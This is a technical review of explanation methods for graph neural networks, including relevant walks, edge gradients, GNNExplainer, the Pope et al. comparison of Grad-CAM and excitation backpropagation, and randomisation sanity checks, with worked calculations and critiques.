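Even a good edge score says little about how edges work together. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, score whole walks. A walk names one node per layer, from the input to the last layer, with each node either sending a message to the next or keeping its own features. For a GCN, the relevance passes down the walk by the rule

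R(k; m,n,…) = Σ over j of [ V(n,m) · F(l−1,k,m) · Ŵ(l,k,j) / Σ over m′, k′ of V(n,m′) · F(l−1,k′,m′) · Ŵ(l,k′,j) ] · R(j; n,…)

where Ŵ = W + γ · W⁺. The fraction is an ordinary LRP rule. The difference is that GNN-LRP, as they call the method, doesn't add up the relevance that a node receives from different nodes above it. It keeps one total per route.

The parameter γ determines how much the rule favours positive weights. At γ = 0 the rule is the basic LRP rule. As γ grows, the rule approaches the z+ rule, so the walk scores approach the probabilities of EB's individual routes.

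Schnake and colleagues justify walks by treating the graph, rather than the node features, as the input to explain. A network with L layers uses the adjacency matrix L times, so it multiplies messages from different layers together. In a network made of linear and ReLU layers without biases, the output splits exactly into terms for groups of L edges. A walk also specifies the order of the edges, which distinguishes a message sent along an edge in the first layer from one sent along the same edge in the last.

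The ring shows that node scores can hide whether a network uses the edges. In case B, the EB map at the input did not change with the number of layers, and it would be the same for a network that ignored the edges and only averaged the nodes' own features. Walk scores distinguish these networks, because two thirds of the probability crosses an edge between different nodes with one graph layer and none does without a graph layer. Adding the walk scores by first node returns the node map, so the walks contain everything in that map.

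Walks can also measure what two parts of a graph contribute together. Schnake and colleagues define the relevance of a subgraph as the total relevance of all walks that stay inside it. In case B, node 1 alone has 2/9 and the empty node 2 has 0, but the pair has 4/9 because it also includes the walk from node 1 to node 2. Node scores just add up, so they can't show this joint effect. The subgraph's score still measures a flow of relevance and doesn't prove that the prediction required both nodes.

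In a network that classified the sentiment of sentences, walks showed that the network had combined "didn't" with "like", whereas a model that treated words separately counted "like" as positive. They also showed that the network treated "Hugh Grant" as positive and "Sandra Bullock" as negative. In a network that predicted how strongly molecules hold together, the average contribution of a bond over 1,000 molecules rose from single to double to triple bonds. The input did not include bond types, so the network had evidently inferred them.

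Schnake and colleagues also added nodes to empty graphs in the order given by each explanation and measured the average output. On their synthetic GCN, the average was 2.72 with walk scores, 2.29 with LRP node scores and 0.75 with random orders. On the sentiment network, however, GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over edges, did slightly better than GNN-LRP at this task.

### The cost of walks

GNN-LRP needs a separate forward and backward pass for each walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with network depth. Ethanol without its hydrogens has only three nodes, but 41 walks in a three-layer network and 1,393 in a seven-layer one.

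Xiong and colleagues solved this problem for subgraphs in 2022 without approximation. Their method sums the relevance at each layer over only the nodes inside the subgraph, so one backward pass gives the total for all the subgraph's walks. For five-node subgraphs and a seven-layer network, the average time fell from 142 seconds to about 10 milliseconds.

Finding the most relevant single walk is harder. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact method for finding the best route through individual features. But a walk through nodes includes many such routes, and the best next step may differ between features. The paper's method for nodes, AMP-ave, therefore replaces some feature-specific quantities with averages when choosing the next node. It worked well for γ of at least 0.2 and poorly for γ = 0.

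AMP-ave was tested on simulated infections among 1,000 people, with a four-layer GCN. The true chain of infection was among the five highest-scoring walks in 94% of cases. Finding the top walk took 0.14 seconds, while scoring every walk would have taken an estimated 100 billion seconds or more.

### When edge gradients equal occlusion

Walks also explain when simple edge gradients are enough. He, Rafiey and colleagues, in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, split the output of a linear network into paths, which are the walks of GNN-LRP:

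y = Σ over paths of c(path) · ω(1, e1) · ω(2, e2) · … · ω(L, eL)

Here c(path) is the path's contribution in the real graph, and e1 to eL are its edges in layers 1 to L. Each path uses exactly one edge per layer, so the output's derivative with respect to an edge's weight in one layer is the sum of c over all paths through that edge in that layer. Setting the weight to zero removes the same terms. Layerwise edge gradients therefore equal layerwise edge occlusion, and the contributions of a layer's edges add up to the output.

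The equality fails if occlusion removes an edge from all layers at once, because a path may use that edge in more than one layer. In case B with two identity layers and V fixed, the gradient of edge 1–2 is 0.92, but removing the edge lowers the class score by only 0.75. The walk from node 1 to node 2 and back uses the edge twice, so the gradient includes its contribution twice, while occlusion removes it once.

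ReLU causes a different problem because removing an edge can switch units on or off. He et al. extend their sum to ReLU networks only on average, assuming that all units are active independently and with equal probability. This assumption is unnecessary for the sum if the network has no biases. Doubling all the edge weights in one layer then doubles the output, so the layer's edge gradients still add up to the output exactly. Only the equality with occlusion becomes approximate. In a four-layer ReLU network that predicted a person's distance from the nearest infection, layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion were still very similar in every layer.

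He and colleagues also use the paths to search for the most relevant walk. On the infection task, their algorithm recovered 99.07% of the true paths, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave. They call the algorithm exact, but it can miss the best walk because it keeps only one onward route per node. Suppose a node receives 3 units of one feature from node a and 2 units of another from node b. The first onward route multiplies these features by 1.4 and 0, and the second multiplies both by 1. The algorithm keeps the second route because its total is 5, compared with 4.2 for the first, and returns the walk from a along that route, which scores 3. The best walk goes from a along the first route and scores 4.2.

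### GNNExplainer and the sign of the gradient

GNNExplainer gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values by gradient descent so that the masked graph preserves the original prediction. Penalties encourage small masks with values close to 0 or 1.

He et al. prove that in a one-layer linear network with two classes, the best mask keeps exactly the edges with positive contributions. For deeper networks, they consider one edge at a time. If the edge's gradient is positive for every mask value from 0 to 1, the best value is 1, and if the gradient is always negative, the best value is 0. Under these conditions, GNNExplainer's mask depends only on the sign of the gradient. The size penalty also pushes the mask values of irrelevant edges to zero, which makes them indistinguishable from edges that count against the class.

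They tested this on a graph of 2,000 nodes in which a one-layer network predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. They compared GNNExplainer's masks with a mask that keeps all edges whose gradient exceeds a small threshold. The average cosine similarity was 0.998, where 1 means the two masks are proportional. Running GNNExplainer for the opposite class recovered the negative evidence. Subtracting this second mask from the first gave a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients.

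On the infection task, the similarity between GNNExplainer and the positive-gradient mask was 0.847. This is hard to interpret alone because a mask of random values between 0 and 1 has an expected similarity of about 0.87 with a mask that keeps every edge. He and colleagues included random and full masks in their comparisons for reference.

They also trained three kinds of graph network, with one to five layers, on eight real datasets. For node classification, a small percentage of edge gradients changed sign as the edge weight went from 1 to 0. For one document in Cora and a two-layer GCN, GNNExplainer's mask had a similarity of 0.957 with the positive-gradient mask. For classifying whole graphs, including molecules, almost all edge gradients changed sign, so the condition in the proof rarely held. The gradient at full edge weight can then have the wrong sign for predicting the effect of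 removing the edge.

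## The 2019 comparison on scene graphs and molecules

Most of the direct evidence comparing Grad-CAM with excitation backpropagation (EB) on graph networks comes from the 2019 conference paper in which Pope and colleagues adapted both methods. They compared the heat maps on five classification tasks, using their own measures of fidelity, contrastivity and sparsity. They recommend Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size and contrastive EB (c-EB) for large ones. The evidence for this advice depends largely on how they defined the measures.

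### The five tasks

Two of the tasks use scene graphs, whose nodes are the objects in a photograph and whose edges are the relationships between them. The photographs come from Visual Genome, a collection in which crowd workers described the objects and relationships in their own words. Pope and colleagues used keywords to sort the photographs into classes. For example, "farm", "cow" and "sheep" put a photograph in "country", while "city" and "downtown" put it in "urban". They removed photographs that matched both classes and treated all relationships as the same kind of edge. For the node features, they ran a crop of each object through a pretrained image network, which gave 2,048 numbers per object.

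The other three tasks use molecules from MoleculeNet, a collection of chemistry datasets. The network predicts whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain in BBBP, whether it inhibits the enzyme β-secretase in BACE, and whether it activates the estrogen receptor in TOX21.

| Task | Positive examples | Negative examples | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country or urban | 3,267 | 3,862 | 0.986 |
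| Indoor or outdoor | 8,290 | 7,971 | 0.963 |
| BBBP | 1,560 | 470 | 0.966 |
| BACE | 691 | 821 | 0.966 |
| TOX21 | 793 | 5,399 | 0.881 |

The test score measures how well a network separates the two classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. All five networks have three graph layers with 128, 256 and 512 features, followed by average pooling and a softmax classifier. Pope and colleagues trained each for 25 passes through 80% of the data with the Adam optimiser.

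The TOX21 network's test score overstates how well it performs, because only 13% of the molecules activate the receptor. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well it identifies these rare molecules, was 0.35, compared with about 0.13 for guessing.

In their separate study of molecules, Pope and colleagues describe a different set-up for the same three datasets, with 100 passes through the data, a validation set and 479 negative examples in BBBP instead of 470. But the explanation scores are identical to those in the conference paper, so the molecule study is not an independent replication.

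### How the measures work

Pope and colleagues scale the two class maps of each graph so that their values together sum to one. They define fidelity as the drop in accuracy after occluding every node that scores above 0.01, averaged over the classes. They do not specify whether occluding a node means zeroing its features or deleting it, or whether they applied each class's map to every graph or only to graphs of that class. The second choice could matter a great deal, because removing the evidence for the wrong class should not turn a correct prediction into an error.

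For the other two measures, they first reduce each map to a yes or no per node, depending on whether the score exceeds a cut-off that they do not state. Then

contrastivity = (nodes marked in exactly one map) / (nodes marked in at least one map)

sparsity = 1 − (nodes marked in at least one map) / (all nodes)

*Supplementary*, the appendix to the conference paper by Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, illustrates this with CAM maps of a 29-atom molecule from BBBP. The two maps mark 14 atoms in total and share none, so contrastivity is 14/14, or 100%, and sparsity is 1 − 14/29, or 52%. CAM's average sparsity on BBBP is only 6%, so either this molecule is very unusual or the illustration uses a higher cut-off.

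Sparsity counts the nodes that either map marks. Two maps that each cover a different half of a molecule have a sparsity of zero, as do two maps that each cover the whole molecule. The size of a single map can be recovered by combining the two measures. Two maps with a contrastivity of C share a fraction 1 − C of the nodes that at least one of them marks, so on average one map covers

(1 − sparsity) · (2 − contrastivity) / 2

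of the graph. This is exact for one graph and approximate for averages over a dataset.

### The results and the advice

Contrastivity and sparsity are percentages here, and the last four rows apply the formula above to the published averages.

| | Country or urban | Indoor or outdoor | BBBP | BACE | TOX21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Fidelity: EB | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
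| Fidelity: c-EB | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Fidelity: input gradient | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Contrastivity: Grad-CAM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Contrastivity: EB | 30 | 68 | 51 | 60 | 49 |
| Contrastivity: c-EB | 81 | 73 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Contrastivity: input gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sparsity: Grad-CAM | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Sparsity: EB | 61 | 64 | 40 | 51 | 30 |
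| Sparsity: c-EB | 59 | 76 | 41 | 53 | 31 |
| Sparsity: input gradient | 12 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One map's share of nodes: Grad-CAM | 49 | 49 | 47 | 45 | 48 |
| One map's share of nodes: EB | 33 | 23 | 44 | 34 | 53 |
| One map's share of nodes: c-EB | 24 | 15 | 31 | 24 | 35 |
| One map's share of nodes: input gradient | 88 | 86 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

Pope and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM Avg, which averages the maps from all three layers. Its fidelity was similar to Grad-CAM's except on TOX21, where it was 0.17, compared with 0.11 for Grad-CAM. Its contrastivity was only 29% to 60%, and its sparsity was below 1% on every dataset.

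Pope and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is generally suitable because it has the highest contrastivity and the second-highest fidelity, but that its low sparsity may be a problem on large graphs. They recommend c-EB for large graphs, although its fidelity is low. They reject the input gradient for class-specific explanations because its maps hardly differ between classes. They advise readers to choose a method that fits the application.

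The claim that Grad-CAM has the second-highest fidelity holds only for the scene graphs. On the molecules, Grad-CAM's average fidelity is 0.21, close to c-EB's (0.22) and below EB's (0.25). The molecule study repeats the claim, although its results cover only molecules and contradict it.

The advice about large graphs goes beyond the data, because the experiments used small organic molecules and the objects in single photographs. The figures for single maps support choosing c-EB for compact maps, but they also show that a typical Grad-CAM map marks about half the nodes, not nearly all of them as its sparsity scores suggest.

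### Fidelity and the number of nodes removed

Fidelity is measured by occluding every node that scores above a fixed cut-off, so a method that marks more nodes usually occludes more of the graph. Patel and Sahni (2022), in *Exploring Explainability Methods for Graph Neural Networks*, varied the cut-off for graph attention networks, which learn how much each node takes from each neighbour. Their graphs were images of handwritten digits, each divided into about 75 patches. As they raised the cut-off and occluded fewer patches, fidelity fell for Grad-CAM and two other methods, but not for guided backpropagation.

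The input gradient's maps cover over 99% of the atoms in a molecule, so its fidelity is roughly the accuracy lost by blanking out the whole molecule, which makes it a useful reference. On BBBP, blanking out nearly everything lowers accuracy by 0.19, and blanking out only the atoms EB selects, about 44% of them, lowers it by 0.18. On BACE, both lower accuracy by 0.38, although EB selects only about a third of the atoms. These results favor EB, though Pope and colleagues didn't test random maps, and removing a random third of the atoms might lower accuracy as much.

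EB scores higher than Grad-CAM on fidelity for all three molecule datasets: 0.18 against 0.17 on BBBP, 0.38 against 0.36 on BACE, and 0.19 against 0.11 on TOX21. EB's two maps together also cover fewer atoms than Grad-CAM's on each dataset. The advantage is most convincing on BACE, where a single EB map is clearly smaller than a Grad-CAM map. On BBBP, the difference is only about 20 molecules, and Pope and colleagues give no margin of error for fidelity. On TOX21, where the gap is largest, a single EB map is probably slightly larger than a Grad-CAM map, so part of EB's higher score may come from removing more atoms.

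On the scene graphs, Grad-CAM has two to four times the fidelity of EB, but it also removes about half of the objects, compared with a third or a quarter for EB. It is unclear whether removing more objects accounts for the whole gap in fidelity. A photograph often contains several objects that reveal its class, and in that case accuracy might hardly change until most of them are removed.

The class sizes also limit what fidelity can measure. If the TOX21 network classified every occluded molecule as inactive, it would still be right 87% of the time, so accuracy could fall by at most 0.13. The input gradient's fidelity of 0.53 is therefore possible only if the network classifies many inactive molecules as active once their atoms are blank. If accuracy counts all molecules equally, predictions for at least 40% of the dataset must change in this way. This fidelity reflects how the network handles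 blank inputs, not which atoms mattered originally.

The fixed cut-off of 0.01 also favours small graphs. Since the scores in the two maps add up to one, the average score for a graph of N nodes is 1/(2N), which is 0.017 for a 29-atom molecule but 0.005 for a graph of 100 nodes. If the scores in the larger graph were perfectly even, no node would exceed the cut-off. EB gives each class half of the total, so an EB map can have at most 49 nodes above the cut-off, however large the graph is. A Grad-CAM map can have up to 99, because one class may receive almost the entire total.

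*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* recommends comparing methods at equal sparsity, for instance by removing the same percentage of nodes for each. Chin and Lee (2025), in *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection*, did this with three networks and three collections of social media posts. They defined fidelity as the share of predictions that changed when they removed the highest-scoring posts. Grad-CAM had higher fidelity than c-EB in all nine combinations of network and dataset, but its fidelity never exceeded 12%.

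The result is less fair to c-EB than it appears. For one of the three networks, c-EB had a sparsity of 1 on every dataset, so its maps were blank, and its fidelity was zero. A blank map gives no order in which to remove posts. The method may have failed because EB requires non-negative inputs, and the node features were text embeddings, which normally include negative numbers. High sparsity alone does not make an explanation good, since a blank map gets a perfect score.

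### Why Grad-CAM's contrastivity is close to 100%

Grad-CAM's contrastivity was at least 99.99% in all five tasks. The way a two-class softmax classifier trains can explain both this and the low sparsity, whether or not the maps are accurate. This explanation is deduced from the training equations, and Pope and colleagues did not report the weights that would confirm it.

Suppose the network learns by reducing the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice with softmax, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. For one graph, the gradient of the loss with respect to a classifier weight is

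∂loss/∂w(c,k) = ( p(c) − t(c) ) · e(k)

where p(c) is the predicted probability of class c, t(c) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and e(k) is the pooled feature. With two classes, both the p's and the t's add up to one, so the gradients for w(1,k) and w(2,k) are equal in size and opposite in sign. Every step that raises one weight lowers the other by the same amount, and their sum stays where it started.

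*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives the general form of this result. Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the gradients for a feature's class weights must add up to zero. The sum of those weights therefore stays constant in the limit of infinitely small training steps. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that a softmax layer has exactly one independent conserved quantity of this kind per feature.

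Kunin and colleagues also show that the larger steps of real training can break conservation laws. Ordinary gradient descent still conserves a plain sum, because each step adds zero to it. Adam rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. With two classes these sizes are equal, so the steps still cancel, but with three or more classes they generally would not.

Each pair of weights can be written as a constant part μ(k), which is half of the starting sum, and a learned part δ(k):

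w(1,k) = μ(k) + δ(k)

w(2,k) = μ(k) − δ(k)

The Grad-CAM scores of node n, before negative values are set to zero and apart from the factor 1/N, are then

s(1,n) = Σ over k of μ(k) · F(L,k,n) + Σ over k of δ(k) · F(L,k,n)

s(2,n) = Σ over k of μ(k) · F(L,k,n) − Σ over k of δ(k) · F(L,k,n)

If the sum with δ is larger in magnitude than the sum with μ, one score is positive and the other negative, so the node appears in exactly one of the two maps. If this happens at every node, contrastivity is 100% and sparsity is zero, regardless of what the network has learned.

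In the worked example's four-node ring, the opposite class weights (2, −1) and (−2, 1) put nodes 1, 2 and 4 in one map and node 3 in the other. Adding 3 to all four weights doesn't change any prediction, but it puts every node in both maps, so contrastivity falls from 100% to zero.

The argument requires the learned part to outweigh the starting weights, which is plausible here. Pope and colleagues used Keras, which by default starts the weights of a layer with 512 inputs and two outputs between −0.11 and 0.11. With their settings, Adam moves a weight by up to about 0.001 per step, so a few hundred steps in a consistent direction would be enough. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, would also shrink the constant part.

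*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) also found that, with long training, the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors of any two classes approaches −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. For two classes this limit is −1, so the vectors point in opposite directions. For ten classes it is about −0.11, so Grad-CAM maps could overlap much more, and contrastivity would be more informative. Networks trained for 25 passes may not have trained long enough for this to happen.

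The c-EB results partly test whether the weights were exactly opposite. If they were, each class would be the other's dual, and the two c-EB maps would never overlap. The measured contrastivity is close to this prediction on molecules (97%) but not on the scene graphs (81% and 73%). The weights in the scene-graph networks were probably not exactly opposite, unless the averages count pairs of blank maps as having no contrast. Small leftovers from the starting weights could affect c-EB more than Grad-CAM, because c-EB scales the evidence for and against a class to equal totals.

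Between 3% and 9% of nodes appear in neither Grad-CAM map. A cut-off slightly above zero would explain this better than leftover weights, since it would drop nodes with weak scores. Leftover weights alone do not explain it, because across several networks they should put nodes in both maps about as often as in neither, and almost no node was in both.

The same argument undermines the case against the input gradient. When the two classes have opposite weights, their scores have opposite input gradients. The method keeps the positive entries for each class, so a node appears in both maps unless all of its gradient entries have the same sign, which is rare with 75 features per atom or 2,048 per object. The two maps may still give a node very different scores, but contrastivity doesn't measure that difference because it is computed after each score is reduced to yes or no.

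EB's lower contrastivity is not necessarily a fault either, since a node with evidence for both classes belongs in both EB maps.

### Recurring groups of atoms

Chemists care less about single atoms than about functional groups, the parts of a molecule that give it a certain property. Pope and colleagues therefore collected the groups that Grad-CAM highlighted repeatedly. In each graph, they kept the nodes that scored above zero and split them into connected pieces of at least two nodes. For each piece s, they counted how often it occurred in the explanations (Ne), in the positive examples (Np) and in the negative examples (Nn), and computed

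Re = Ne / (Np + Nn)

Rp = Np / (Np + Nn)

Rn = Nn / (Np + Nn)

They ranked the pieces by Re and used the other two ratios to show how specific each piece was to a class. A piece that occurs once in the data and once in the explanations would get a perfect Re of 1, so they reported only pieces that occurred more than ten times.

The top results for BBBP included groups of three halogen atoms, such as three fluorines or three chlorines on one carbon. Amides were common for BACE and aromatic rings for TOX21. For the scene graphs, the top pairs were "shelf" and "toiletries" for indoor, "blue sky" and "clouds" for outdoor, "ground" and "straw" for country, and "pole" and "traffic lights" for urban. Pope and colleagues place little weight on the scene-graph pairs because they constructed those classes themselves.

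The ranking depends on the data as well as the network. In the molecule study, Pope and colleagues used only explanations of positive molecules that the network had classified correctly, so Re cannot be larger than Rp. A group that is equally common in both classes can therefore never score above 0.5, even if Grad-CAM highlights it every time. A group that occurs almost only in positive molecules can rank much higher. Counting groups in the labelled data, without any network, would identify many of the same candidates.

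The molecule study also reports one case where Grad-CAM did better than c-EB, which highlighted only part of a benzene ring. Pope and colleagues suggest that there may be an optimal level of sparsity, which could depend on the application. A complete ring is easier for a chemist to recognise, but it is not necessarily the more faithful explanation. Three graph layers spread information across the whole ring, so Grad-CAM could highlight all six atoms even if the network relied on the input features of only a few. EB also found a group of interest in one BBBP example, where it highlighted a carbon with three fluorines.

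The molecule study treats the maps' agreement with known chemistry as validation, citing, for example, earlier experiments on halogens and the blood–brain barrier. The conference paper is more cautious and says that further experiments are needed to determine whether the groups are chemically valid. This caution is justified, because the agreement makes the maps plausible but doesn't show that the network used those groups.

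The quality of the data is another reason for doubt. *Just Because You Published It Doesn’t Mean It’s Right*, a blog post on standards in chemical machine learning, calls the MoleculeNet datasets "significantly flawed" and advises against using them. A heat map could still correctly describe a network trained on flawed data, but the network itself might have learned the wrong chemistry.

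## Whether the heat map depends on the model and the class

Pope and colleagues did not test whether their heat maps depended on what the networks had learned. A map can highlight a plausible group of atoms merely because those atoms have large features, in which case an untrained network might produce much the same map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

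### Randomising the weights and the labels

The model randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones and compares the heat maps from before and after. Adebayo and colleagues did this mainly in a cascade, starting at the output layer and working down towards the input. Their data randomisation test trains a new network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. The new network can memorise the shuffled labels almost perfectly, but it does no better than chance on new data. A method whose maps barely change in these tests is no use for debugging the network.

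Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, a standard image network, in 17 steps, and the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that had exaggerated this result, but in their own run the map still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass their tests. The Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights did, and they were more disconnected in networks trained on shuffled labels.

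The measurements for Grad-CAM are less clear than this verdict. One measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 if they are identical. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps changed among the least, about as little as those of guided backpropagation. This is probably because enlarging the coarse last-layer grid leaves most patches nearly uniform, and SSIM is close to 1 for two uniform patches of similar brightness. This problem should not arise for the node scores of a GCN.

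The result also depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the scores. With gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation because the method multiplies the gradient by the photograph itself. The maps still looked similar when the comparison ignored signs, but the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once. Plain EB has no negative scores, so its maps can be compared only by the magnitude of their scores.

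Adebayo and colleagues did not test EB. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) tested LRP, whose maps also kept the structure of a bird after several blocks were randomised. A modified version removed much of that structure.

### Why the z+ rule loses the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found that most relevance propagation methods fail the randomisation test, and they offered a mathematical reason. EB multiplies its probabilities by one matrix per layer. Each column of the matrix Z(l) belongs to one unit and lists the probabilities of stepping from it to the units below, so no entry is negative. If p holds the probabilities at the top, the map is

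Z(1) · Z(2) · … · Z(L) · p

Sixt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an endless product of non-negative matrices tends to a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector c:

Z(1) · Z(2) · Z(3) · … = c · γᵀ

Multiplying this matrix by any vector v gives c times the number γᵀv, so the later layers can change only the scale of the map, which normalising removes. In EB every column adds up to one (unless probability is lost), so even the scale is fixed and all classes have the same map.

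A network with two units per layer shows how this happens. Suppose the walker stays on the first unit with probability 0.8 and on the second with probability 0.7. If one walk starts on the first unit and another on the second, their probabilities of being on the first unit are 1 and 0 at the start, and 0.8 and 0.3 one layer down. The gap halves with every layer and is about 0.001 after ten layers.

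The general proof uses a similar idea. The columns of a non-negative matrix, drawn as arrows, form a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each arrow with a mixture of the old ones. The mixture contains no negative amounts, so the new arrows lie inside the old cone. The cone narrows at each step until only one direction is left.

The theorem requires matrices of bounded size that approach a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only when they have no non-zero entry in the same row. In EB, this means that the walker cannot reach any common unit from the two starting units.

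Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with sizes based on VGG-16, another image network. After seven multiplications, the columns were indistinguishable at the computer's precision. For trained networks, they introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevance at a high layer with two random vectors, propagated both downwards, and measured the cosine similarity between the results at each layer. A value of 1 means the two results point in the same direction, whatever the starting vectors were.

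They ran this test on 200 photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network with average pooling before its classifier. The z+ rule, which they tested under its LRP name, was among the fastest to converge, and its similarity exceeded 0.99 in both networks. Even in a six-layer network, the median similarity was above 0.999999. The basic LRP rule, which keeps negative weights, did not converge.

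They also compared the map for a photograph's correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, without changing any weights. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

DeepLIFT provides further evidence that the missing negative terms are responsible. It propagates differences from a reference input and lets relevance change sign as it moves back through the network. It was the only modified backpropagation method that passed, but it converged too when Sixt and colleagues blocked the exchange between positive and negative relevance.

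CAM and Grad-CAM avoid this problem because they use the last layer's features and ordinary gradients, but this does not make them faithful. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) counts Grad-CAM among the methods that explain a smoother substitute for the network, in this case a part of the network, and are less faithful as a result. In a GCN, the last-layer vectors also still mix information from different atoms.

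### What contrast can restore

Sixt and colleagues agree that contrastive EB (c-EB) makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but they note that it subtracts only at the final layer and that the matrices below still converge. They expect additional fully connected layers to make the maps insensitive to the class again. They conclude the same about contrastive LRP, which subtracts a map for all the other classes.

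Because EB's total is fixed, the class and its opposite would have the same map if the matrices had converged completely, and the difference would be zero everywhere. Before that point a small difference remains, and normalising the map enlarges it. In the network with two units, the difference between the two walks shrinks from (1, −1) to (0.001, −0.001) after ten layers, but setting the negative value to zero and normalising gives (1, 0) in both cases.

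As more units are added, the differences shrink at different rates, and normally a single pattern outlasts the rest. The heat map for each class then shows either the positive or the negative half of this pattern, and classes differ only in which half they show. In a very deep GCN applied to a chain of atoms, for example, c-EB would tend to highlight one end of the chain for some classes and the other end for the rest.

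### What this implies for a graph convolutional network

Sixt and colleagues did not test graph networks, so the implications for GCNs are deduced from EB's equations. A GCN's perceptron, where the walker stays at the same atom, is equivalent to a 1×1 convolution in an image network, which combines the features at each position without using neighbouring positions. Sixt and colleagues point out that in such a convolution the columns for different positions are at right angles, a case the theorem excludes, so the convergence happens separately at each position.

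Within an atom, walks from different last-layer features probably converge fast. In a network with the layer sizes that Pope and colleagues used, if the weights are random and spread evenly around zero and all features are equally active, the probabilities for walks from two different last-layer features have a cosine similarity of about 0.38 after one perceptron, 0.99 after two and 0.9999 after three. The division of an atom's probability among its input features then barely depends on the last-layer feature where the walk started.

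In excitation backpropagation, a node's score is the total over all its features, and a perceptron doesn't change that total. In a network made only of perceptrons, the node scores at the input would therefore be the same as at the last layer and would keep all of their class contrast.

Averaging over neighbours spreads the loss from one atom to the next. *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers* treats this step as an ordinary layer with the adjacency matrix as its weights, which adds another non-negative matrix to the product. The table below shows how much probability two walks have in common if they start at opposite atoms of a ring. The table is for the case where each feature has the same value at every atom, so only the aggregation matrix V determines the steps.

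| Probability in common | 3 layers | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 6 atoms | 59% | 88% | 99% |
| Ring of 12 atoms | 7% | 29% | 60% |

The loss is greatest in deep networks and small graphs. With three layers, two walks that start more than six bonds apart cannot end at the same atom, so the scores of a large molecule cannot converge completely. ResNet-50 is more vulnerable because its last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7×7 positions, and each 3×3 convolution takes information from up to nine of them. An atom in an organic molecule usually takes information from no more than five atoms, including itself. Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence across the whole picture in ResNet-50.

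In a GCN with average pooling, the class therefore influences the EB map mainly through how much probability each atom receives at the last layer. The next step to a neighbour can still depend on the class. After two perceptrons, the walker's remaining steps probably depend little on the class, so they blur the map in nearly the same way for every class. Trained weights could preserve more of this dependence than random ones, for instance if separate groups of features carried the evidence for each class through all the layers.

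Node classification is more prone to this problem because, without pooling, the walks for all classes start at the same document. The class can influence only which features the walk uses to leave that document. In a deep network, a Cora document's EB maps for all seven classes could become almost identical.

Replacing the classifier with a random one would also change EB's heat map less than Grad-CAM's. At the last layer, EB adds up a node's features with non-negative weights. If these are the positive parts of random weights drawn uniformly from a range centered on zero, each node's score is roughly proportional to its total activation. The typical deviation is 1.29/√K of the score, where K is the number of equally active features. This is about 6% for 512 features and 18% for 50, so the EB maps from two random classifiers should look alike. Grad-CAM adds up the same features with weights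 of both signs, so its scores have no such common pattern.

In the trained three-layer networks of Pope and colleagues, EB had a contrastivity of 30% to 68%, so it evidently kept some contrast between the classes. It is hard to say how much, because two nearly equal maps would still differ at nodes whose scores were close to the cut-off. The higher contrastivity of c-EB does not answer this, since c-EB removes whatever the two maps have in common and normalising enlarges the rest.

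### Objections to randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, 2022) argue that these tests are a poor way to rank explanation methods. They blurred the patches of photographs that each method scored highest and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat gradient methods on this measure, although they did worse on the randomisation tests.

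Part of the explanation is that the randomisation test gives noisy maps good scores. Binder and colleagues prove that SSIM between two maps is expected to be very low if the maps are statistically unrelated. A method that returned random dots would therefore score very well without explaining anything. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps.

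Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers discard part of the input, no change above them can make it relevant, so a faithful map should leave that part blank before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which copy values past a layer, randomising one layer may hardly change the output. Binder and colleagues found that the class scores of a ResNet-34 before and after randomising one layer were strongly correlated.

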